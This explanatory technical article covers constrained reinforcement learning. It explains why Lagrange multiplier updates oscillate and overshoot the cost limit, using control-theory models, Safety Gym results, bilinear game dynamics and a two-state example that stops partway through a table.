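# Multiplier oscillation, constraint overshoot and damped Lagrangian updates in reinforcement learning

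## Constrained reinforcement learning and the learned penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a separate quantity, the cost, below a fixed limit. Reward measures how well the agent does its task, and cost measures something the designer wants little of, such as collisions, excess speed or motor wear. The usual way to enforce the limit is to multiply the cost by a weight, the Lagrange multiplier, and subtract the result from the reward. During training, the weight increases while the cost is over the limit and decreases while it is under. This method is simple and often produces an agent that stays within the limit, but the multiplier tends to swing too far in both directions during training. Much research since 2020 has tried to damp these swings.

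### A limit on expected cost

For example, a small wheeled robot on an open floor might earn reward for reaching a marked goal, after which a new goal appears somewhere else. Circular patches on the floor count as hazards. The robot can drive through them, and they often lie on the direct path to the goal, but each time step inside one adds 1 to its cost. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the designer will accept an average cost of 25 per episode.

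The policy, π, is the rule that turns the robot's sensor readings into actions. In deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network with parameters θ, and training means changing θ. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, and its expected value under the policy is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The cost return J_C(π) is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. (Where episodes have a fixed length, experimenters often drop the discounting and simply add up the costs.) A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the collection of everything that defines the problem: the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward function, the cost function and the cost limit d. The task is then to

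maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The violation is g = J_C(π) − d, which is positive when the policy exceeds the limit d. The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so a policy with a cost of 0 in half of its episodes and 50 in the other half exactly meets a limit of d = 25.

### The multiplier as a price

Instead of using a constraint, a designer could pick a fixed penalty per unit of cost and train the agent on reward minus penalty. Ray, Achiam and Amodei give two reasons against this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. First, nobody can work out beforehand which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If it is too small, the agent remains unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may not learn anything. Second, a fixed penalty doesn't account for safety during training, even if the final policy is safe. OpenAI, which released their work,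 explained the alternative in *Safety Gym* (2019) with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. In the constrained version, the designer picks the acceptable collision rate and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

The fine is the Lagrange multiplier λ. It enters through the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The policy update pushes L up and the multiplier update pushes it down. Minimising over λ enforces the limit. If the policy is over the limit, the bracket is positive and increasing λ lowers L without bound, so no such policy can be optimal when λ is free to vary. If the policy is under the limit, L is lowest at λ = 0 and the penalty disappears. The solution is a saddle point, a pair of policy and multiplier where changing the policy alone cannot raise L and changing the multiplier alone cannot lower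 it. There the optimal multiplier λ* is either zero, because the limit does not bind, or positive, with the cost exactly equal to d.

Training alternates two gradient steps. The policy step, also known as the primal update, is

θ ← θ + η(∇J − λ∇J_C),

with learning rate η and gradients taken with respect to θ. The multiplier step, or dual update, is

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I(J_C − d)),

where K_I is the dual step size and a batch of recent episodes supplies an estimate of J_C. Suppose that K_I is 0.01 and the robot's latest episodes cost 40 on average. The violation is 15, and λ rises by 0.15. If a later batch costs 20, λ falls by 0.05. The maximum with zero, the projection, matters when λ is already small: from 0.03, a fall of 0.05 would end at −0.02, and a negative price would pay the robot for driving into hazards. The projection stops it at 0.

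The multiplier λ has units of reward per unit of cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies λ* by the same constant. A multiplier of 10 may therefore be a severe penalty in one task and a negligible one in another, and a dual step size that works in the first task may fail in the second.

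### The rescaled objective

A large λ causes a practical problem. The gradient in the policy step contains the term λ∇J_C, so when λ reaches 35 the cost part of the step is 35 times as long as it was at λ = 1, and steps of that size can wreck a neural network policy. Stooke and colleagues therefore train the policy on

(J − λJ_C) / (1 + λ).

The constant λd drops out because it does not depend on the policy. Dividing by 1 + λ does not change the best policy for a given λ, only the step size. With u = λ/(1 + λ), the objective becomes (1 − u)J − uJ_C, so u is the share of the weight placed on cost, with the rest on reward.

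| λ | Weight on cost, u | Weight on reward, 1 − u |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 35 | 0.972 | 0.028 |

As λ rises from 10 to 35, the weight on cost barely changes, while the weight on reward falls to less than a third of its earlier value. At λ = 35 the robot is learning almost exclusively to stay out of hazards. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is among the later papers that keep this weighting.

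### Why the training run matters

Constraint violations during training matter when a policy learns on real equipment. If all learning took place in a simulator and only the finished policy ran on a machine, they would use up only computing time. Stooke and colleagues cite wear on a robot's parts and surroundings. OpenAI describes a factory arm that flails at random at the start of training and could hit people nearby. A barrier around the arm would protect them, but systems that operate under a wider range of conditions will not always have such a simple remedy. Ray and colleagues expected training to move out of simulators because some settings, especially those involving people, are too hard to simulate well.

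For such uses, the constraint has to hold for every policy the agent tries during training (π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on), not only the last. This is much harder, and standard algorithms cannot fully achieve it because, as Ray and colleagues concede, an agent with no model of its surroundings and no memory of old episodes has to keep running into hazards to learn about them, so the realistic aim is fewer and smaller violations.

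Most published comparisons do not measure how much the cost oscillates during training. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, observe that many benchmark studies rank algorithms by the return and cost of the final policy. Under that measure, a run whose cost swung between 5 and 65 during training but happened to end at 20 gets the same cost score as a run that stayed at 20 throughout.

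### Measuring violations

Studies of damping commonly use four measures. The violation rate is the share of training iterations, or of episodes in some studies, in which cost exceeds the limit. The mean violation magnitude is the average excess, with compliant iterations counted as zero. Cumulative violation is the sum of the excess over training, Σ max(0, J_C − d), which Stooke and colleagues use as their figure of merit. Final return is the average return at the end of training, and it is needed because a robot that stands still outside the hazards scores perfectly on the other three measures.

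These measures can disagree. Here are two invented runs of eight iterations each, with a limit of 25:

- Run A: 65, 40, 10, 0, 5, 45, 20, 15
- Run B: 28, 27, 28, 27, 26, 27, 26, 27

| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 37.5% | 100% |
| Mean violation magnitude | 9.4 | 2.0 |
| Cumulative violation | 75 | 16 |
| Sum of g, with negative values included | 0 | 16 |
| Average cost | 25 | 27 |
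| Cost at the last iteration | 15 | 27 |

Run A does better on violation rate, average cost and final policy, but Run B did far less harm in excess of the limit. Most engineers would prefer Run B, which would never have broken the limit if its designer had aimed for 22 and kept 3 in reserve. A similar reserve would not have kept Run A within the limit. (A study that averages the excess over violating iterations only would report 25 for Run A and 2 for Run B, so the denominator is worth checking.) These measures also disagree in real runs, though by less. When Zhang and colleagues tried several settings of one parameter on a racing-car task, one setting had a violation rate of 33% and a mean magnitude of 5.8, while another had a slightly higher rate, 34%, but a mean magnitude of only 3.9.

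Much of the theory uses the signed sum (the row in which Run A scores 0), which lets a safe episode offset an unsafe one. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses the term "error cancellations" and notes that a bound on the sum of the positive parts implies a bound on the signed sum, but not the reverse. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) defines both versions and justifies the stricter one: an agent should not be able to make up for large early violations by being very safe afterwards. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In the experiments of *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), plain gradient updates of policy and multiplier did better than a stabilised version when errors could cancel, even though the policies kept oscillating from episode to episode. The stabilised version did better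 when errors could not cancel.

Average cost has the same weakness, since a run with violent swings in cost can have the same average as a steady one. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this, but they recommend the cost rate, the total cost of training divided by the number of steps, for the sensible reason that it counts every unsafe event, including those below the limit. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, a rate of 0.025 means that cost averaged 25 per training episode, which is within the limit. Run A has exactly that rate.

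None of these measures captures how cost is distributed within an episode. Eckel and colleagues draw two paths with similar total cost, one of which spends up to eight consecutive steps in the forbidden zone and the other at most three. They propose scoring the longest unbroken stretch relative to episode length, because they consider a long violation more harmful than several brief ones. This argument is reasonable for a robot in a hot area but weaker when each contact does immediate damage.

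### The vocabulary of feedback control

The multiplier update is a feedback loop, so it can be described in control engineering terms. In a cooling system that should hold a room at 20 degrees, the target is the set point, the thermometer reading is the measurement, and the difference between them is the error, which is positive when the room is too warm. The valve that lets in cold air is the actuator, and its position is the control input. A PID controller sets this position by adding three terms, each weighted by a gain (K_P, K_I and K_D). The proportional term scales with the present error. The integral term scales with the accumulated error, so it grows while the room is too warm and shrinks only when the room is below 20 degrees. The derivative term responds to the change in the measurement, so it adds cooling while the temperature rises, even before the room passes 20 degrees. In constrained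 reinforcement learning, the set point is the cost limit d, the measurement is the estimated cost J_C, the error is the violation g, and the control input is λ, which acts on the policy update. The standard multiplier update adds K_I·g at every step, so it has only an integral term.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Most of the experiments on damped multipliers use one of two related sets of simulated tasks. OpenAI released the first, Safety Gym, in November 2019. It has three robots: Point, which turns and drives on a plane; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and twelve controls. Each robot can be assigned to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. The obstacles include hazards like those in the example above, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins, and the layout changes at random with every episode. By default,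 the cost is 1 for any step in which something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. Eighteen environments have constraints, at two levels of difficulty, and names such as PointGoal1 or DoggoButton2 combine the robot, the task and the level.

Ray and colleagues ran the first comparison on these tasks with a limit of 25. Their reference was an unconstrained agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that restricts how far the policy moves in one update. Over the eighteen environments, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier finished with an average of 2.6% of the reference agent's excess cost and 24% of its return. Constrained Policy Optimization, which recomputes its penalty at each update, kept 78% of the return but also 59% of the excess cost. The learned multiplier became the baseline because it enforces the constraint, though it gives up much of the return. These figures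 cover only the end of training.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces the successor to Safety Gym. The software link between Safety Gym and its physics simulator, MuJoCo, received no updates after 2021, so the new suite connects to MuJoCo directly. It adds two robots (a racing car and an ant), tasks with camera input, tasks with several agents, and velocity tasks in which a simulated walker earns reward for moving fast and incurs cost for its speed. Ji and colleagues report that the constrained algorithms met the cost limit on the velocity tasks but oscillated markedly on the navigation tasks, which have random layouts. The velocity result holds for averages over the six tasks but not for each task. On the humanoid walker, one multiplier method ended at 2.38 times the limit. Ji and colleagues also caution that simulation results may not carry over to complex, safety-critical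 real-world applications.

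## Why gradient ascent on the multiplier lags and overshoots

The form of the multiplier update alone can cause the oscillation that Ji and colleagues reported on navigation tasks. Most papers call this update gradient ascent because the policy minimises the Lagrangian while the multiplier maximises it. Each step uses only the latest violation, but the multiplier holds the sum of all earlier ones.

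### A running total of past violations

Leave the projection at zero aside for the moment. Applying λ ← λ + K_I·g over and over gives

λ_k = λ₀ + K_I (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{k−1}),

where g₀, g₁ and so on are the violations at successive updates. The multiplier is thus an integral controller. Stooke and colleagues made this observation the starting point of their work, Zhang and colleagues write out the same sum, and a general text, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), now teaches the update this way.

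The sum gives old violations the same weight as new ones, and only episodes below the limit can cancel them. Suppose the wheeled robot exceeds its limit of 25 by 15 in ten successive batches, with K_I = 0.01. The multiplier λ rises by 1.5. If the cost then drops to 20 and stays there, λ falls by 0.05 per update and needs 30 updates to return to its earlier value. For most of that time, the robot is still penalized heavily for violations that have ended. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez et al., 2024) describes the resulting cycle, in which a multiplier that is too small lets the policy ignore the constraint and one that falls too slowly pushes the cost far below the limit.

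As long as g is positive, λ rises, even if the cost is already falling fast. The penalty is therefore heaviest when the cost returns to the limit, so the cost keeps falling past it. λ then falls for as long as the cost is below the limit, even once the cost is rising again, so the penalty is lightest just as the robot starts to violate the constraint again.

If a violation oscillates as sin(ωt), its running total oscillates as sin(ωt − 90°), a quarter of a cycle later. In a run that Stooke and colleagues show on DoggoButton1 with a cost limit of 200, the cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training, 90 degrees out of phase. They call this phase shift characteristic of badly tuned integral controllers.

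The shift is weaker evidence than it looks because λ is by construction the running total of g, so any regular oscillation in cost would produce the same quarter-cycle lag, even one unrelated to the multiplier. An analysis must include the policy's response to λ to show that the update itself can generate the oscillation.

### Platt and Barr's oscillator

Platt and Barr (1987) studied gradient ascent on the multiplier in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, more than thirty years before the work on Safety Gym. They wanted neural networks whose outputs satisfy constraints exactly, such as the constraint that a travelling salesman's route passes through every city. They minimised a function f(x) subject to g(x) = 0, where x is the network's state vector. Constrained reinforcement learning fits this form when the limit binds, with the policy parameters θ as x, the negative return −J as f,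 and J_C − d as g.

In continuous time, with a prime for the rate of change, the two updates are

x′ = −∇f − λ∇g,

λ′ = K_I·g.

(Platt and Barr set K_I to 1, and Stooke and colleagues add the constant.) Differentiating the first equation with respect to time gives

x″ = −(∇²f)x′ − λ(∇²g)x′ − λ′∇g,

where ∇²f and ∇²g are the Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives that describe how the functions curve. Putting K_I·g in place of λ′ leaves one equation without any λ′ in it:

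x″ + A x′ + K_I·g∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. The last term is the spring force, which pulls the state back to the surface where g = 0 and grows with distance from it. The matrix A is the friction, or damping. The first term is inertia. Plain gradient descent has no inertia, so the policy stops when its gradient vanishes. Here the inertia comes from the multiplier, which keeps pushing the policy after the violation that built it up has gone.

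Platt and Barr prove convergence with an energy argument. They define the total energy as ½|x′|² + ½K_I·g², the sum of kinetic energy and energy stored in the spring. This total changes at the rate −x′ᵀAx′ along the path. If A is positive definite, so that this rate is negative for every direction of movement, and the state stays bounded, the system loses energy until it comes to rest on the constraint. They show that a quadratic objective with a linear constraint satisfies the condition.

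The damping therefore comes entirely from the curvature of the objective and the constraint, and the step size K_I does not appear in A. When Platt and Barr applied the method to recovering a codeword from a noisy signal, the objective was linear and contributed no curvature. The method oscillated without damping until they added a quadratic penalty on the violation. In reinforcement learning the matrix is A = −∇²J + λ∇²J_C, which is not guaranteed to be positive definite for a neural network policy. Where it is not, movement in some directions adds energy.

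The units of cost affect the oscillation. Replacing g by kg leaves the solution in place but multiplies the spring term by k², because the constraint's scale affects both the multiplier's growth and the constraint's effect on the policy. Counting each hazard contact as 2 instead of 1, and doubling the limit to match, therefore in effect quadruples K_I. Platt and Barr report that, as k grows, the state starts to oscillate around the constraint, and then both the frequency and the time to convergence increase.

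### A model with one cost and one multiplier

A smaller version of the equation has an exact solution. Let the robot's policy be a single number x, its expected cost per episode, and let its return be bx − ax²/2. Cutting through more hazards earns more reward, but each extra unit of cost earns less than the one before. The constant a is the rate at which this marginal reward falls.

Write u for the violation x − d. (In the discussion of the rescaled objective, u meant the weight on cost; from here on it is the violation.) The policy follows the gradient of reward minus penalty, so

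u′ = b − ax − λ = λ* − λ − au, with λ* = b − ad.

The optimal multiplier λ* is the marginal reward at the limit, the price at which one more unit of cost is no longer worthwhile. Differentiating once more and using λ′ = K_I·u gives

u″ + a·u′ + K_I·u = 0.

The damping ratio of this equation is ζ = a/(2√K_I). The cost oscillates when ζ is below 1 and returns without oscillating when ζ is 1 or above. The ratio increases with the curvature a and decreases with the step size K_I, so a faster multiplier always makes the system more prone to oscillate.

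If d = 25, a = 0.2 and b = 6, then λ* = 1. Without a penalty, the robot would settle at a cost of 30, five above the limit. Training starts with the cost at the limit and λ at 0, so the cost initially rises at a rate of 1 per unit of time.

With K_I = 0.01 the damping ratio is 1, and the solution is u = t·e^(−0.1t). The violation grows for 10 units of time and peaks at 10/e, or 3.68, when λ has reached only 0.26. At that point the penalty provides about a quarter of the effect that stops the cost from rising further, and the robot's diminishing reward provides the rest. The cost stays more than 1 above the limit until t ≈ 36, and it doesn't oscillate because it never falls below the limit.

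With K_I = 1 the damping ratio is 0.1, and the cost rings:

| Time | Violation, u | Multiplier, λ | Position in the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Start |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.83 | Cost at its highest |
| 3.2 | 0 | 1.73 | Cost back at the limit, λ at its highest |
| 4.6 | −0.63 | 1.13 | Cost at its lowest |
| 6.3 | 0 | 0.47 | Cost back at the limit, λ at its lowest since the start |
| 7.8 | 0.46 | 0.91 | Second peak |

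The multiplier reaches its extremes in the rows where the violation is zero. It peaks about 96 degrees after the violation, rather than 90, because the oscillation is decaying, with each cycle about half the size of the last. When the cost first returns to the limit, λ is 1.73, well above the value of 1 that would keep the cost at the limit.

Two further step sizes show the trend:

| K_I | Damping ratio, ζ | First peak of the violation | Period | Highest λ |
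|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 3.68 | none | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 2.09 | 20.9 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 6.3 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 1.91 |

A larger K_I acts like a stiffer spring. The cost leaves the limit at the same initial speed in every row, and a stiffer spring stops and reverses it sooner. When damping is weak, both the first peak and the period shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√K_I. Stooke and colleagues found this pattern on DoggoGoal2 with a limit of 50, where cost oscillations became smaller and shorter as they increased K_I over a wide range. This is better evidence for the oscillator than the phase shift is, because an oscillation with an outside cause would not be expected to change its period with the multiplier's step size.

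Stooke and colleagues report that the oscillations eventually disappeared at the top of the range, whereas in the model a faster multiplier only makes them smaller and less damped. Noise in the cost curves could have hidden small swings, though their paper doesn't test this. The model also contradicts Platt and Barr's remark that convergence takes longer as the constraint gets stronger. Once the modeled cost oscillates, its swings shrink as e^(−0.1t) whatever the value of K_I. Their remark concerned problems with many dimensions, and a model with a single cost variable may be too simple to reproduce it.

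The last column of the table suggests a drawback of a very large K_I. As K_I grows, the swings in cost shrink, but the swings in λ do not. They approach a range from 0 to 2, so the robot is trained alternately to ignore hazards and to give them twice the correct weight. Stooke and colleagues saw something similar on DoggoButton1 when they compared K_I = 0.001 with K_I = 0.1. The faster multiplier removed the cost oscillations, so the cost curve alone would suggest that the problem was solved. But the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), jumped between its extremes during the first 500 iterations, and the final return was lower. They attribute the lower return to this erratic penalty.

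### The violation needed to build a multiplier

Rearranging the running total gives a result that doesn't depend on the model. If λ starts at λ₀ and settles at λ*, and the projection never acts, then

g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + … = (λ* − λ₀)/K_I.

The multiplier's starting value, required final value and step size determine the net violation over the whole run. Given these, the policy's learning algorithm and the shape of the reward make no difference to the total. A multiplier that starts at zero can reach a positive λ* only if violations outweigh the slack from safe episodes. With λ* = 1 and K_I = 0.01, the net violation is 100, which could be four batches at 25 over the limit or a hundred batches at 1 over.

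Because this is a signed sum, the harm done can be much larger. In the model with K_I = 1 the net violation is 1. To find the positive part alone, note that each half-cycle has 0.729 times the area of the one before, and that the first half-cycle, the initial excess, has an area of 1.729. Every second half-cycle is an excess. The positive part is therefore

1.729 × (1 + 0.729² + 0.729⁴ + …) = 1/(1 − 0.729) ≈ 3.69.

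The cost falls below the limit by a total of 2.69, which cancels most of the excess in the net figure but does not undo the robot's earlier collisions with equipment.

| K_I | Net violation | Total excess over the limit | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 15.4 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.69 | 2.69 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.96 |

A tenfold increase in K_I always divides the net violation by ten. It reduces the total excess by a smaller factor, only about √10 (3.2) when K_I is large. A proof that bounds the signed sum of violations would therefore overstate the benefit of fast multipliers.

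The identity also gives the minimum net violation if integral control alone is to avoid oscillation. In the model, a damping ratio (ζ) of at least 1 requires K_I ≤ a²/4, so the net violation is at least 4(λ* − λ₀)/a², or 100 with the numbers above. Sohrabi and colleagues, who derive the same one-variable equation, state that gradient ascent cannot reach critical damping (ζ = 1). This is true of the case they plot, where the curvature and the step size are both 1 and ζ is 0.5, but with a step size of 1/4 gradient ascent alone would reach ζ = 1. Their practical point still holds, because the smaller step slows the multiplier and increases the net violation. A proportional term can supply damping without the smaller step.

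Standard convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has nearly settled at each value of λ before λ changes again. Stooke and colleagues note that a policy may therefore violate the constraint for many iterations before the penalty takes full effect. By the identity, a slower multiplier takes smaller steps, so more violation must accumulate for λ to rise by the same amount.

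Since the net violation is fixed, a large excess early in training has to be offset by a shortfall later. Suppose a designer guesses λ* correctly and starts there, but the untrained robot begins with a cost of 65. The initial excess pushes λ above λ*, and λ can return only if the cost later falls below the limit by the same total amount, which makes the robot more cautious than the constraint requires.

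The *Case Study* in the documentation for OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, attributes the oscillations of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier to the difficulty of choosing the multiplier's initial value and learning rate. Both appear in the identity, and raising λ₀ from 0 to 0.9 would shrink every violation in the model tenfold. But tuning λ₀ requires knowing λ*, and Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found no general rule for its value. They trained agents at many fixed multipliers on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and ten random seeds, and found the multiplier at which the cost met the limit. This value differed from task to task, and only multipliers close to it gave high returns while respecting the limit.

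### What the model leaves out

The model has no noise. In practice, each multiplier update uses a cost estimated from a batch of episodes. With λ* = 1, a typical estimation error of 10 moves λ by about 0.1 per update at K_I = 0.01 and by about 10 at K_I = 1. Noise therefore limits how large K_I can be, but overshoot also occurs without noise. Sohrabi and colleagues trained image classifiers under a constraint that at most 30% of the prunable network stay active, a quantity they could compute exactly. The networks started almost fully active, so the multiplier accumulated large violations from the first step. With gradient ascent, the networks ended at about 16% active and were less accurate than networks that stopped near 30%.

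Delay has a stronger effect. In the model, λ responds to the present cost, but a training run measures the cost of policies that have already changed. Stooke and colleagues collected 128 time steps from each of 104 parallel simulations per iteration, so a 1,000-step episode spans about eight iterations and its total cost reflects about eight successive policies. Adding a short measurement delay τ to the model reduces the damping from a to roughly a − K_I·τ. At K_I = 1, a delay of 0.2 time units removes the damping entirely and the cost cycles forever, while at K_I = 0.01 this takes a delay of about 27.

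*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the root cause as multiplier adjustments that lag behind rapid shifts in the policy's behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues also cite lag. This common explanation can refer to two kinds of lag. An integral controller always has a quarter-cycle lag, even in the slowly dying oscillation above, but this lag cannot sustain a cycle if the objective supplies enough damping. A measurement delay offsets that damping. The two lags need different remedies because a change to the update rule can compensate for the quarter-cycle lag, while the measurement delay also depends on how the experimenter collects episodes.

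Discrete updates cause a similar loss. The equations assume many small steps. If the policy and the multiplier instead each take one full step per unit of time, both based on the old values, the peak for K_I = 0.01 rises only slightly, from 3.68 to 3.87. The case with K_I = 1 no longer converges, and its swings grow by about a third with every step. If the multiplier moves first and the policy responds to the new value, the swings die out again.

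The model also assumes that λ* is constant. A robot that learns to reach goals more quickly gains more from each shortcut through a hazard, so the penalty needed to deter it rises during training. If λ* rises at a steady rate r, λ can keep pace only while the violation stays at r/K_I. With K_I = 0.01 and λ* growing by 0.02 per unit of time, the cost stays 2 above the limit for as long as that growth continues. Stooke and colleagues add that even a multiplier that starts at λ* may drift away from it, because the policy is only partly optimised at each iteration.

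Experiments by Spoor and colleagues give some evidence that no single multiplier is right for a whole run. On two of their four tasks, agents with a gradient-ascent multiplier did as well as agents trained with the best fixed value. On the other two, button pressing and box pushing, they did better. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to agents learning very differently when the penalty changes during training. If they are right, some movement of λ is useful, and a method that held it constant would lose some return.

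The projection changes the total violation needed to reach λ*. Early in training, a robot that barely moves has a cost well under the limit, and without the projection λ would fall far below zero. Violations would then have to raise λ back to zero before any penalty applied. Because the projection resets λ to zero instead, the net violation over the whole run is lower than (λ* − λ₀)/K_I. The identity still holds exactly from the last moment at which λ was zero, so the climb from there to λ* takes a net violation of λ*/K_I. The basic update has no upper bound on λ, so λ can grow far above λ* during a long violation, which is how windup begins.

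## Rotation around the saddle point

In the model with one cost and one multiplier, damping comes from the curvature a, and at a = 0 the cost oscillates forever. A CMDP has no curvature if the policy is described by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time the agent spends on each state-action pair. Expected reward and expected cost are then weighted sums of these shares, so the Lagrangian is linear in the shares for a fixed λ. It is also linear in λ for fixed shares. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) treats the policy and the multiplier as two players in a game of this form, where gradient descent-ascent can circle the saddle point without reaching it.

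### The game xy

The simplest example is the bilinear game

min over x, max over y of xy,

where x and y can be any real numbers. One player changes x to lower the product, and the other changes y to raise it. The saddle point is (0, 0). Setting a = 0 and K_I = 1 in the earlier model gives exactly this game, with x as the violation and y as the amount by which λ exceeds λ*.

Suppose both players take a gradient step of size η at the same moment:

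x ← x − ηy, y ← y + ηx.

The joint step is (−ηy, ηx), and the vector from the saddle point to the current position is (x, y). Their dot product is −ηxy + ηxy = 0, so the two are perpendicular. By Pythagoras, each step therefore multiplies the distance from the saddle point by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step, or by a factor of 1.64 after 100 steps and 145 after 1,000.

Each of these steps turns the pair by 5.7 degrees, so a full turn takes 63 steps and increases its distance from the saddle point by 37%. The distance grows at any positive step size, but at η = 0.01 it grows by only 3% per turn, and infinitely small steps would trace a circle.

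The result changes if the players take turns, so that the y-player responds to the new x:

x ← x − ηy, then y ← y + ηx.

Substitution shows that these alternating steps leave x² + y² − ηxy unchanged. For η below 2, this keeps the pair on an ellipse around the saddle point, so it neither escapes nor converges. At η = 0.1 the ellipse is nearly a circle, and the pair's distance from the saddle point varies by about 5%. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues, 2018) proves this boundedness for a general bilinear game. It states the result for any step size, but above η = 2 the ellipse becomes a hyperbola and the steps diverge.

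A training program that updates λ from the latest episodes and then trains the policy with the new λ takes alternating steps. If the cost estimate is late, the program loses the advantage of alternating. When the estimate is exactly one update old, shifting the multiplier index by one step turns the alternating equations into the simultaneous ones, and the iterates spiral outward instead of circling. This is the discrete version of the measurement delay that removes damping in the earlier model.

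Gidel and colleagues also show that only the product of the two players' step sizes affects whether the pair converges. Halving the dual step size while doubling the policy's learning rate therefore does not affect convergence. This is consistent with the standard advice to make the multiplier slower than the policy, because that advice relies on curvature, and with a = 0 the damping ratio is zero for every K_I.

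Weak damping limits how fast the updates converge, even when it prevents permanent cycling. A bound by Gidel and colleagues, applied to the earlier model, implies that a simultaneous step leaves at least a fraction 1 − ζ² of the squared distance to the saddle point. With a damping ratio of ζ = 0.1, even the best step size shortens the distance by only 0.5% per step.

### Averages and current policies

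Average-iterate convergence means that the running averages of the policy and the multiplier approach a saddle point, while last-iterate convergence means that the current policy and multiplier approach one. For example, when a point keeps moving around a circle, its average position approaches the centre, but the point itself stays the same distance away.

Adding up the y-player's simultaneous steps gives the average of x over K steps:

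average x = (y_K − y₀)/(ηK).

In a constrained problem without projection, the same sum gives an average violation of (λ_K − λ₀)/(K_I·K). This is the earlier net-violation identity divided by the number of updates, K. If λ stays within fixed bounds, the average violation tends to zero as K grows, however widely the cost swings.

Without the bounds, the average need not converge. Moskovitz and colleagues write that gradient descent-ascent converges on average in the game xy, but Gidel and colleagues write that averaging cannot make the outward spiral converge. The formula supports Gidel and colleagues. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the average is 0.26 from the saddle point after 100 steps but 1.44 away after 1,000, farther than the starting point.

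CMDP theory avoids this problem by restricting both players to bounded sets. Occupancy measures already form a bounded set, and *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) keeps λ between zero and an upper bound above λ*. The ordinary projection at zero also limits the spiral. In the model with a = 0, the oscillations grow until λ reaches zero. λ then stays at zero until the cost returns to the limit, and each later cycle starts from the same point and has about the same size. A real run may therefore cycle steadily under an update that would diverge without the projection.

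An average occupancy measure corresponds to a mixture policy, which the designer runs by saving every policy from training and drawing one at random at the start of each episode. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) analyses convergence over such mixtures and notes that primal-dual methods generally need averaging to converge. The mixture's expected cost can meet the limit even though some of its policies far exceed it. Averaging also doesn't make training safer, because the agent has to run all of those policies before they can be averaged.

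Averaging the network's parameters would produce a single policy, but generally not the right one. For example, if a network with one hidden unit outputs w₂·tanh(w₁s) for an input s, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give identical outputs because the two minus signs cancel. Their average, (0, 0), gives zero for every input. In a small test by Moskovitz and colleagues, the running average converged when the policy was a table of action probabilities, but the average of the parameters did not converge when the policy was a network with 16 hidden units. This is limited evidence, though the algebra gives no reason to expect larger networks to do better.

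Using the last policy is also risky because the outcome depends on where in the cycle training ends. In an experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), the plain primal-dual method was still oscillating at the end, and its final policy violated the constraint.

### A two-state example

Moskovitz and colleagues built a tiny CMDP with two states and two actions, in which reward and cost are the same. One action leads to the first state and gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The other leads to the second state and gives neither. The constraint limits the first action to at most half of the agent's steps.

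Let p be the discounted share of steps with the costly action. The Lagrangian is

L = p − λ(p − ½) = (1 − λ)p + λ/2.

The best reply is to always take the costly action (p = 1) when λ is below 1 and to never take it (p = 0) when λ is above 1. At λ* = 1, the first term is zero, so every policy is equally good.

Suppose training finds the full best reply before each multiplier update, with K_I = 0.1. Every violation is then either +0.5 or −0.5, and λ moves by 0.05. Starting at 0.02 avoids landing exactly on 1:

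| Update | λ | Best reply, p | Violation | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.12 |
| … | … | 1 | +0.5 | … |
| 20 | 0.97 | 1 | +0.5 | 1.02 |
| 21 | 1.02 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| 22 | 0.97 | 1 | +0.5 | 1.02 |

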